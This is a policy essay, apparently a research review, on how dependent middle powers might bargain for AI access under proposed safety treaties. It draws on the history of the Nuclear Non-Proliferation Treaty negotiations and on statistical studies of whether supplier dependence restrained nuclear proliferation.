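*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that the best strategy for middle powers depends on how fast the frontier advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap or open-source ones, a gap it calls the "frontier premium". Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

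In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies have systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because these companies have learned to stop rivals from training cheaper models on the systems' outputs. The United States can restrict access to these systems and has good reason to, since they would be powerful tools for cyberattacks and war. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise some middle powers to find a place in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

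The two variables also affect each other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) cites an estimate that open-source models trail proprietary ones by five to twelve months. Whether that lag matters depends on how quickly people can use what the better model discovers. As Leicht pointed out to Reed, being a few months late with a new material hardly matters if every product takes 24 months to reach the market. If AI also speeds up manufacturing and testing, the leader can use those months to build, learn and improve again before the follower has started. A lag that stays the same in months can therefore become a much greater disadvantage.

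In safety agreements, a supplier's threat to cut off access is weak when the gap between the best models and the rest is small, because a state that loses the best model can use one that is nearly as good. Promises of access are also less valuable, so states will accept less restraint in return for them. Limits on a few frontier developers would do less good too, since many others would be close behind. A large gap makes trading restraint for access far more valuable to a dependent state, but that is also when the leader has the strongest reasons not to share. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, a leader that is far enough ahead offers the follower nothing.

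Winter-Levy and colleagues say that leverage at a chokepoint is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. This is probably true, but not many governments can act on it. They cite Taiwan, which bet on semiconductors in the early 1980s, as an example of a big bet that paid off. A country starting today might not have its chokepoint until long after a fast race was over. Where the right choice is unclear, they recommend gathering information and keeping options open, which is sensible but leaves open how much a government should spend. The responses they describe governments and analysts favouring include national models, joint projects, chokepoints and faster adoption, but not international limits on AI.

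### Aligning with one power or brokering between two

The British think tank Chatham House recommends four strategies in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026): specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other states, or hedge. Alignment is the most controversial, because it means committing fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The paper's main example of alignment is the United Arab Emirates, which became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. The country gave up hopes of full technological independence, but used its money and energy to win large investments and access to advanced models.

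Alignment with a superpower resembles the Vassal's Wager, except that the weaker state negotiates terms while it still has something to offer. Chatham House's paper advises governments to put those terms in writing, including when the superpower may suspend access, and to keep enough expertise at home to leave if necessary. It acknowledges that the arrangement is still a bet that the superpower will be willing and able to keep its side. That bet is the weakest part of the argument, because the June 2026 cutoff applied to American allies as well as everyone else, and a written guarantee might not have survived an order that Washington justified by national security. Defenders of alignment can reply that the cutoff was brief, and that a state with no agreement would have had even less to appeal to.

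A state aligned with the US or China would probably join a safety regime if its patron did and stay out if its patron stayed out. Its signature would therefore be better evidence of policy in Washington or Beijing than of its own view of the risks.

Tran thinks some middle powers can do better by keeping a position between the United States and China. Tran argues that it is hard to understand how AI systems reach their results, even with full access to them, so regulators have to judge them by tests, audits and records. Medical regulators similarly approve drugs based on clinical trials without knowing exactly how the drugs work. Authority then passes to whoever runs the tests and audits. Since the United States and China can't verify each other's claims about AI, a technically competent state that both trust could do it for them.

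Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and draws on South Korea, Singapore and India. Swing states can delay commitments while keeping ties to both sides, align with one side on some issues only, or develop standards that both can accept. A state that wants to certify AI systems benefits from a safety treaty that requires certification. But a state that delays to keep its options open will not want to sign early, when formal models suggest agreement is easiest to reach.

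The argument also depends on the superpowers accepting an outside verifier. South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, so China has reason to object, and either superpower might prefer its own intelligence services to Singaporean auditors. Brokerage looks more plausible for technical standards than for inspecting the most secret data centres. Tran's three cases illustrate how brokerage might work, but all three countries are well placed to try it, so the cases can't show how often it succeeds.

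Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also supports sharing, arguing that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful choice. Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent and expects AI to make this worse.

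### What the treaty designs offer

A safety treaty could change these calculations by giving dependent states something in return for restraint. The most demanding design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies combine safety rules with a promise to share AI's benefits.

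| | MIRI's agreement | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a dependent state gives up | Large training runs, some AI research, unmonitored chip clusters | Frontier training without approved safeguards | Lax rules for frontier AI, trade that helps non-members build it |
| What it gets | Supervised computing power, safe applications, help with costs | Permission to import large numbers of the best chips | Options such as subsidised models, computing capacity, training or cash |
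| What backs the benefit | A coalition led by the United States and China | Certification by an international agency | A commitment by the states that gain most from AI |
| Penalty for staying out | No chips, trade restrictions, sanctions, possibly sabotage or force | No large imports of the best chips | No access to frontier chips or models |

Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations and requiring approval for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, so the limit would end any serious attempt by France or India to catch up. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

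The same limits would apply to the United States and China, which makes this the only one of the three designs in which the leaders also stop. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this design to a wartime alliance between rivals and contrasts it with nonproliferation, which keeps a dangerous technology away from some actors while others go on developing it. The gap between the leaders and dependent states would not widen, but existing models would stay in use, so American and Chinese companies would keep whatever lead they had, possibly for decades. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan in which the two superpowers would verifiably slow down instead, as part of a deal among all major powers. That plan would require less of everyone, but the leaders would keep advancing.

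A halt gives dependent states more bargaining power than a race does, because others will eventually overtake a leader that has stopped. A leader that is still racing can ignore followers far behind it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. By their figures, better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, so after three years a developer could use about 4 × 10^22 operations to match a model that takes 10^24 today. They would therefore restrict research as well as chips.

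MIRI's plan for states that stay outside an agreement offers rewards but relies largely on coercion. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring would cost them a lot relative to the size of their economies, so the founders would pay most of the early costs. Outsiders would lose access to new chips while their old ones wore out. They would also face import bans on their AI services, since unregulated companies could otherwise undercut everyone else. If a project came close to superintelligence, MIRI's *Summary* says that members could ultimately carry out narrow cyber or military operations against it. MIRI thinks economic pressure would work because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the United States, China or both.

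The agreement's weakest point is how it protects members after they join. Its governing council would begin with just the United States and China, so the two countries that dependent states most fear would control the benefits. Scher and colleagues say the council could admit others, particularly states with leverage over AI development. Members would keep control of their chips at home, but the coalition would decide whether they could replace them. Leaving would be difficult because, according to MIRI, a state that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large clusters, and other countries could still act against it if it raced afterwards.

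Belfield's design offers a clearer exchange, in which states that meet safety standards could import the best chips in quantity. An international agency would set the standards and check each state against them, and states that failed could try again. Only a few suppliers would have to take part, namely the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that each type of nuclear equipment subject to international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

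Belfield considers three objections. States might smuggle chips or develop their own, importers might resent a system that divides the world into suppliers and supplicants, and China might see it as hostile. Belfield wrote in 2024 that smuggling was small, but that reply looks weaker now, because Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's computing power was smuggled in. The reply on China is more convincing, because the agreement would offer China a way to regain access, which existing export controls do not. The reply on resentment is less complete. Belfield argues mainly that critics have to compare the proposal with existing export controls, and acknowledges that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could object.

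Some of the hardware Belfield describes could make the resentment worse. One type of chip would stop working properly unless it kept receiving a digital licence from abroad. This would discourage smuggling, but it would also let a foreign government switch off any data centre built with these imported chips. Another type would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it. If dependent states were among those parties, they could veto the leaders' training runs as well, which is a far stronger guarantee than a promise of access.

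O'Keefe offers the most to states far behind, and argues that the likely recipients should take the lead in saying what benefits they want. This is partly because some poorer countries feel that similar promises about nuclear technology fell short, and partly because China may offer help with fewer conditions. O'Keefe also notes that a state could accept chips and models, then leave the agreement and keep them. Suppliers can avoid this by offering only remote access, but a dependent state then has to trust them not to end it for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute. Benefits that a state could more easily keep after leaving the agreement also protect it better if the supplier breaks the agreement.

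O'Keefe suggests that the states coordinating export controls adopt procedures to restrain their more powerful members. Chokepoint states are in the best position to insist on such procedures, since all three designs depend on their cooperation. The Netherlands or South Korea could demand a vote on any decision to cut off a member that had followed the rules. A country in the Compute Desert could ask for the same protection, but it would need a chokepoint state to argue its case.

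## How non-nuclear states bargained over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Proposals to give dependent states access in return for restraint have one large precedent, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that no civil nuclear material goes into weapons. In return they got promises of civil technology and disarmament talks. Many of them relied on other countries for reactors, fuel or military protection, so their bargaining is evidence on whether dependence leads to agreement, and on what terms.

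### Technology in return for inspection

President Eisenhower proposed the exchange underlying the treaty in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The nuclear powers would give uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, but its uranium bank remained minor because suppliers preferred to deal with buyers directly. The United States signed dozens of agreements that offered research reactors and fuel in return for a promise of peaceful use and, usually, inspection.

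Some buyers of nuclear technology saw early on that inspections would fall on states that needed outside help. In 1956 Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic programme, objected that states able to supply themselves would escape inspection. That year Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. In return, India promised to use them peacefully, but did not have to accept inspections.

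Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, writes that both superpowers helped spread nuclear technology for political reasons, and that almost 20 years passed before most governments recognised the danger. Timerbaev took part in the treaty talks as a Soviet diplomat, so the book is well informed about Moscow's thinking but rather generous to it.

### What the first drafts left out

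The talks took place in Geneva, in a committee of eighteen states that the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. Eight members, including India, Brazil, Mexico, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt), belonged to neither bloc. Each superpower presented a draft in 1965. Neither draft contained an article on peaceful technology or an obligation to disarm, and both would have made the treaty permanent.

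| What non-nuclear states wanted | Who pressed for it | What the treaty gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear technology | Mexico, with Brazil, Nigeria and Romania | Article IV: a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of the "fullest possible exchange" |
| Disarmament | The United Arab Republic, Mexico, Sweden, Romania | Article VI: a promise to negotiate in good faith |
| Regular reviews | The United Arab Republic, Sweden | Article VIII: a conference after five years, then every five years if a majority asks |
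| A limited term | Italy and West Germany, with Swiss support | Article X: a conference after 25 years to decide how long to extend the treaty |

In August 1967 the superpowers offered a single paragraph on technology, which protected each member's right to peaceful research. Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, wanted a legal duty to help. He argued that non-nuclear states would be giving up experiments they might otherwise have carried out, so it was only fair that they share in what the nuclear powers learned from theirs. Italy went further and proposed that the nuclear powers regularly hand over fissile material to members. Timerbaev recalls that neither superpower liked these ideas, but both made concessions in January 1968 and again that spring, when the General Assembly debated the text. Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the "ransom" for non-nuclear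 signatures was getting out of hand.

Article IV promised less than it seemed to. It sets no quantities, prices or dates, and it doesn't oblige any supplier to sell to a particular buyer. Mexico had asked for a firmer commitment in at least one area, peaceful nuclear explosions, which some governments then hoped to use for digging canals. A cable in the National Security Archive's *The Mexican Amendments* contains its proposal that help with these explosions should not be "withheld because of extraneous considerations". The final treaty promised the benefits without discrimination and at low cost, but left these words out. Buyers of nuclear fuel would have welcomed a similar clause ten years later.

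The superpowers at first offered only a statement of good intentions on disarmament in the preamble. Mexico then drafted an article that listed what they should negotiate, including the destruction of all nuclear stocks. The superpowers adopted the article's general wording but removed the list. Sweden got them to specify "nuclear" disarmament and an end to the arms race "at an early date". Romania wanted concrete steps within five years, but the Soviet Union rejected this as likely to wreck the treaty.

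Non-nuclear states were also divided over how hard to bargain. Rodriguez writes in *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* that Mexico wanted stronger disarmament language but opposed delaying the treaty until disarmament took place. In June 1968 its chief negotiator, Alfonso García Robles, recommended that Mexico not sign that year unless the Soviet Union promised to respect Latin America's nuclear-free zone. Mexico signed the following month anyway, and the Soviet Union did not make that promise until 1978.

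Western European states cared more about the treaty's length. Italy, West Germany and others didn't want to be bound permanently if their neighbours went on to build bombs, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The 25-year term only partly addressed this concern. Timerbaev points out that under the treaty's text, the conference held at the end of the term could extend the treaty indefinitely, for one fixed period or for several, but could not end it.

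The superpowers also controlled the timetable. According to a declassified history by the US arms-control agency (U.S. Department of State, 2018), Washington was concerned that non-nuclear states were due to hold their own conference in August 1968, where opponents of the treaty might organise around demands that neither superpower would accept. American diplomats therefore pressed for a vote before the summer and told governments that wanted further amendments that there was no time.

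### What the vote was worth

The General Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. India, Brazil, Argentina, France and Spain were among those that abstained.

The large majority is poor evidence of restraint. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) notes that Israel, South Korea and Taiwan all voted in favour. All three later built nuclear weapons or moved towards doing so. Australia also said it would vote yes. American officials who visited Canberra that April found that the Australians wanted to know how close to a bomb the treaty would let them get, so that Australia would not be behind if India or Japan suddenly withdrew. The Americans replied that members could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material, provided inspectors had access. A State Department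 analyst warned at the time that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" this way and then leave the treaty.

Joining the treaty was a more serious step than voting for it. *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (CSSS JMCNS, 2019) explains that a state that made a binding promise gave others a basis for coercing it if it broke that promise. About 60 states signed on the first day, 1 July 1968, but West Germany, Italy, Japan and Switzerland, which had the industry to build a bomb, did not.

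### West Germany: protection and delay

West Germany depended on the United States for its defence and for much of its reactor fuel. In 1954 it had promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, so signing the NPT would mainly extend that promise to Moscow and the rest of the world. Even so, Finance Minister Franz Josef Strauss threatened to resign if the government signed.

The Soviet Union wanted West Germany's signature more than any other. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Soviet leadership that the treaty would make sense only if West Germany and similarly advanced states joined. West Germany therefore had more influence than most members of the Geneva committee, although it had no seat there. President Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty. Working through the United States and Italy, West Germany helped secure a clause saying that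 inspections should not hamper industry. It also obtained American assurances that NATO's nuclear planning could continue. Euratom, the European Community's atomic agency, kept its own inspection system, which the IAEA would verify.

West Germany still worried that NATO's protection might end before its own obligations under the NPT did. NATO's members could leave the alliance from 1969, whereas the NPT would run for at least 25 years. In February 1968, West Germany asked for a solemn presidential declaration that American forces would stay ready to defend Europe for as long as the allies wanted. The United States would not make the declaration, but it offered to reaffirm the alliance and said that a fundamental change in NATO's guarantee would justify leaving the NPT. A compute-dependent state would face the same problem if it accepted a permanent limit in return for access that its supplier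 could end after a few years.

Nuclear fuel supplies also mattered in the bargaining, although American officials avoided openly using them as a threat. Belgium asked what would happen to its supplies if Euratom and the IAEA failed to agree on inspections. The State Department and the arms-control agency wanted to mention the treaty in a letter to Euratom about future deliveries. The Atomic Energy Commission objected that Europeans would read this as a condition of supply and become less willing to join the treaty, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk removed the reference. The letter also did not promise fuel unconditionally.

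West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor, leading a coalition that favoured it. It ratified in 1975, once Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on inspections. Because it relied on American protection, West Germany was very unlikely to refuse permanently, but the timing depended on an election and on getting the inspection terms it wanted. This fits Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader makes concessions to a follower close enough to worry it. Few states that depend on others for compute are that close to the leaders today.

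### India: a refusal that cost little at first

India imported reactors from Canada and the United States, but it had no ally committed to defending it against China, which had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. The superpowers promised the treaty's non-nuclear members action through the UN Security Council, where either superpower could veto it. Sweden's delegate said this was a small result for so much effort, and India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, saw no value in the promise.

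Canada, India's main nuclear supplier, pressed India to sign the treaty. The Canadian High Commissioner warned Vikram Sarabhai, head of India's atomic programme, that staying out could harm relations between the two countries, and Sarabhai reacted angrily. Canada proposed a joint approach with Britain and the United States, but the British thought heavy pressure unwise while the talks continued. The United States made its own "hard-sell effort", but expected India to sign once it felt isolated. On 18 April 1968, an Indian cabinet committee decided against signing.

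Refusing to join the treaty did not cut India off from nuclear imports. The treaty required suppliers to insist on inspection of the nuclear material and equipment they exported, but not of the buyer's other nuclear activities. A non-nuclear member had to open all its civil nuclear activities to inspectors, whereas a non-member could keep importing without opening the plants it had built itself. Timerbaev considers this an omission that benefited India, Pakistan and Israel. In the terms of the race models, India did not need to show restraint to get access.

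In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful, using plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied. Canada then stopped nuclear cooperation with India. India finished a half-built Canadian-designed power reactor by itself and later built more of the same type. Losing its supplier slowed India's civil nuclear programme for years, but India still did not join the treaty.

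### Brazil: building first, inspection later

Brazil objected to the treaty on grounds that also appear in current debates about AI. Its foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, accused the superpowers of denying developing countries the right to a technology of their own. Its military-led government did not want a 25-year "technological freeze" and insisted on the right to peaceful nuclear explosives. American officials replied that no one could tell such a device from a bomb. They told Brazil it could stay out as long as it did not obstruct the treaty, and Brazil abstained. Argentina and Chile also stayed out, partly because Brazil did.

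Brazil bought its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because its plants were fully booked, and made its fuel contracts for Brazil's next reactors conditional. A year later Brazil signed a deal with West Germany for up to eight reactors and, more importantly, for the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium. West Germany had joined the NPT only weeks before. The deal was legal because the IAEA would inspect what West Germany supplied.

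The United States tried to stop the sale and failed, but the German enrichment method proved impractical and only one of the reactors opened. From the late 1970s the Brazilian armed forces ran a secret parallel programme that inspectors could not check, and in 1987 the government announced that it could enrich uranium. But in 1991 Brazil and Argentina, both under civilian rule by then, set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 and still enriches uranium, under inspection.

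Suppliers contributed little to the final agreement. Brazil accepted inspection by Argentina, a neighbour at a similar technical level, after both had learned to enrich uranium and had less reason to fear each other. This suggests that a country with its own AI programme could still accept limits later, though the years of secret nuclear work were dangerous and either country might have gone on to build a bomb.

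### What these cases can prove about motives

The records on India contain at least three explanations for its refusal to sign the treaty. Gandhi spoke of China and Pakistan. Sarabhai told the American ambassador that the treaty was discriminatory, but two months later he told a visiting American scientist that he had no personal objection to it and that the difficulty was political. The US embassy concluded that the cabinet had decided entirely on domestic grounds. All of these reasons may have played a part, but the documents don't show how much each one mattered, and each speaker had an audience to consider.

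West Germany and other industrial states also had an incentive to choose arguments that sounded respectable. They complained that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. Timerbaev's book records the suspicion that the complaint was cover for a reluctance to renounce the bomb, which no government could comfortably admit. A minister who objects to AI inspections because of trade secrets could likewise be sincere or be protecting a national AI programme.

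A few good cases can still disprove a general rule. India's refusal shows that importing reactors does not guarantee a signature, and West Germany's delay shows that a protected ally does not automatically do what its protector asks. Belgium's questions also show that its officials considered fuel. But a few cases cannot show how common a motive was, or what India would have done if all its suppliers had threatened to withdraw in 1968.

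Historians study West Germany, India and Brazil because those states argued over the treaty for years and left extensive records. They were unusual, since most early signatories had no nuclear industry and little to argue about. Historians also rely heavily on American files, which record only what foreign officials chose to tell American diplomats.

Researchers disagree even about how much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive notes that US intelligence in the mid-1960s thought as many as 15 countries had incentives to build them, but only five more have since done so, and one of those, South Africa, gave its weapons up. Morten Maerli and Sverre Lodgaard, two Norwegian analysts, credit the treaty with much of the difference. The political scientist Etel Solingen gives more weight to whether leaders thought a bomb would help them stay in power. Statistical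 studies are better suited to this question because they can compare many states at once.

### When suppliers changed the terms

India's test persuaded suppliers that the existing rules were too weak. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union and the United States, began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published common export rules, which called for special restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium technology. Buyers had no part in writing these rules. Many developing countries thought the group was taking back what Article IV had promised, while suppliers replied that the promise had never covered help towards a bomb.

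The United States went further on its own. Its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 barred sales of reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states unless they opened all their nuclear plants to inspection, including those they had built themselves. After a grace period of about two years, the condition also applied to contracts already signed.

The hardest case was Tarapur, a power station north of Bombay with two American reactors. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply its fuel for 30 years, and India agreed to allow inspections and use no other fuel there. India argued that a later American law could not cancel an international agreement whose terms India had kept. American critics answered that India had already made a nuclear explosive using a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes, and that no supplier should have to keep selling after that.

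In 1980 President Carter approved two more shipments of fuel for India's Tarapur plant over the unanimous opposition of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The House of Representatives voted to block them, but the Senate let them through by 48 votes to 46. Two years later the US and Indian governments agreed to let France take over the supply. China and then Russia sold fuel for Tarapur after the French arrangement ended, and India never opened all its nuclear plants to international inspection.

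The United States had a stronger argument about India's conduct than about the contract, but the contract was what worried other buyers. Brazil had not tested a nuclear device, yet it also lost American refuelling for its Westinghouse reactor. Joining the NPT did not protect buyers from new conditions either. In 1977, Canada stopped uranium shipments to the European Community and Japan for about a year, until they accepted stricter terms, although most of these customers had already joined the treaty.

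Buyers concluded that a promise of supply would last only until the supplier changed its policy. Some looked for a second source. The United States had been almost the only Western seller of enriched uranium, but European states were building plants through two joint ventures, Urenco and Eurodif, and each interruption in supply strengthened the case for them. Most customers still stayed in the treaty and kept importing. Supplier pressure also worked on states that needed protection as well as technology. South Korea gave up plans for a French plutonium plant in 1976 after Washington put both reactor finance and the wider alliance in doubt.

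The main suppliers generally began requiring buyers to open all their plants to inspection only in 1992 and 1993. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from this rule. India could now import reactors and fuel for its civil plants while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT. Supporters of the exemption said it brought more Indian plants under inspection. But India had refused the bargain and still got most of the benefit after 34 years, and members that had given up the bomb could reasonably resent that. An AI agreement that rewards restraint with chips could be damaged in the same way if a supplier later made an exception for a valuable partner.

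### Strains after the bargain became permanent

In 1995, the 25-year conference in New York extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. Timerbaev writes that members agreed only after the nuclear powers had reaffirmed their commitment to disarm. Non-nuclear states gave up the chance to bargain at each renewal, which a series of fixed terms would have given them. They kept the reviews every five years, but these work by consensus and cannot force a nuclear power to do anything.

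Many non-nuclear states were frustrated with Article VI and wrote a new treaty without the nuclear powers. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. Neither has any NATO member, nor Japan, South Korea or Australia, all of which rely on American nuclear protection. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the talks, and it cast the only vote against. Dependence on American protection had helped bring these allies into the NPT and later helped keep them out of the ban, as Washington wanted in both cases.

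The latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page final draft forward because he saw no consensus. One main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Many other states wanted the text to express concern about the IAEA board's finding that Iran had breached its inspection agreement.

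The 2015 review conference failed when the United States blocked a proposal about the Middle East, and the 2022 one failed when Russia objected to language about its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. These failures were not mainly a revolt by states that depend on others for technology. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds wider divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Delegates in New York still expressed general support for the treaty, and its obligations remain in force. But since 1995, a dissatisfied member has had few ways to press its case other than withholding consensus or leaving, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

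## What statistical studies say about dependence and nuclear restraint

West Germany, India and Brazil all relied on foreign nuclear suppliers but behaved very differently, so their histories alone can't show whether dependence generally restrains states. Statistical studies comparing many states over decades suggest that dependence restrained a state when its supplier could credibly threaten to cut it off, and gave it more freedom to act when several suppliers wanted its business. The evidence is limited, though, because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons.

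### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing NPT members with non-members does not show whether the treaty restrains states, because the states that join may be the ones that would have complied anyway. Researchers call this a selection effect. Suppose that 10 states out of 100 want a bomb. The other 90 join the treaty, the 10 stay out, and 5 of those 10 build one. Half of the non-members then have the bomb and none of the members do, even though the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

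Selection makes sanctions look less effective than they are. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, Matthew Fuhrmann points out that sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases once a weapons programme had started. However, a government that expects sanctions to hurt may never start a programme, so it never gets sanctioned. The governments that go ahead mostly have little to lose or want the bomb unusually badly, so sanctions will usually fail against them even if the threat has deterred everyone else.

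In 2016 Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to isolate the NPT's effect by adjusting for the reasons states join. They still found that states that had ratified it were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. No such adjustment can be perfect, since governments hide how much they want a bomb. Kaplow (2015) infers their preferences from the treaties and organisations they have joined. Other countries are less likely to sanction a state that is pursuing nuclear weapons, or to attack its nuclear facilities, if its memberships suggest that it supports nonproliferation. Signing a treaty therefore earns a government some trust, even though it may not deserve it.

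### When one supplier could cut a state off

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) used data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 to look for states that sanctions had deterred. Dependence here means economic and security reliance on the United States. Miller's later book measures it by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country.

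The study relies on a change in American policy. Before the mid-1970s, a government could reasonably doubt that Washington would punish a friendly state for seeking the bomb, but Congress then wrote the threat of punishment into law. Under the current version of one such law, the Glenn Amendment, a state that acquires a bomb loses a wide range of American assistance and trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the president cannot simply decline to apply it.

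If the threat worked, dependence should have restrained states only once the threat became credible, and Miller found this pattern. From the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and only insulated, inward-looking regimes pursued them. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from around the time of the study, nearly a dozen states had started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since.

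This is a better test than counting failed sanctions, because it includes states that Washington never had to sanction. Miller's later statistical models also account for whether each state had ratified the NPT. But Fuhrmann objects that when the treaty came into force in 1970, it may have changed the rules even for states that didn't join. The years after 1970 and after 1976 overlap so much that statistics can hardly separate the two explanations. Julia Macdonald, another participant in the roundtable, adds that the main nuclear suppliers began coordinating their exports at about the same time. So Miller's evidence that dependence began to restrain states in the 1970s is stronger than the evidence that American law was the reason.

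The law was also less automatic in practice than its text suggested, because a supplier can drop its threat when another goal matters more to it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help and gave Pakistan's nuclear programme a lower priority.

South Korea and Taiwan are the most useful exceptions to the record of failed sanctions. Both depended heavily on the United States and gave up nuclear programmes they had already started. Miller argues that they had started before the threat of sanctions was credible and so had underestimated the consequences. For AI, this suggests that a supplier's pressure would work best on dependent states that started national programmes before they knew the supplier's terms. A government that starts one after hearing the terms has probably decided that it can accept being cut off.

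Military protection is another form of dependence. According to *Article Review 50* (Miller, 2016), 12 of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons, although alliances are usually thought to prevent proliferation by making the weaker state feel safe. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that reassurance is not enough, because no ally can be sure how long protection will last, and that the protector must also threaten to leave and promise to stay if the ally gives up its programme. Gerzhoy expects this to work only when the ally relies heavily on the protector's forces.

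Gerzhoy tested the argument on one country, West Germany, between 1954 and 1969. West German leaders were interested in a bomb, so the study avoids the problem of examining states that never wanted one, but one case is not enough to tell how often such threats work. In the review, Miller also asks how many troops or how much consultation it takes to reassure an ally. West German interest in a bomb revived when President Johnson dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, even though American troops stayed.

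A threat also needs a believable promise that compliance will end the pressure. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief that does not depend on concessions in unrelated disputes.

Researchers disagree about how well rewards work. Miller's book argues that they work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe replies in the roundtable that a reward is a sanction in reverse, and should work if it is generous and believable. In Coe's view, American offers failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to get the benefits whether or not they stopped their nuclear weapons programs. By the same reasoning, offering a dependent state chips in return for signing an AI safety agreement will change very little if the state expects its supplier to keep selling to it anyway.

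### When suppliers competed

Importing nuclear technology makes a state more dependent on its supplier, but also more capable of building a bomb. Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that states receiving help under these agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. An energy programme makes a hidden weapons programme easier to detect and gives a government more to lose from sanctions.

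The two studies measure different things, since a country can sign a cooperation agreement without ever running an energy programme. Selection also complicates Fuhrmann's result, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civil nuclear help. Still, the studies reach different conclusions about whether supplying a dangerous technology adds more to the buyer's capability or to the supplier's leverage, and that question is important for AI.

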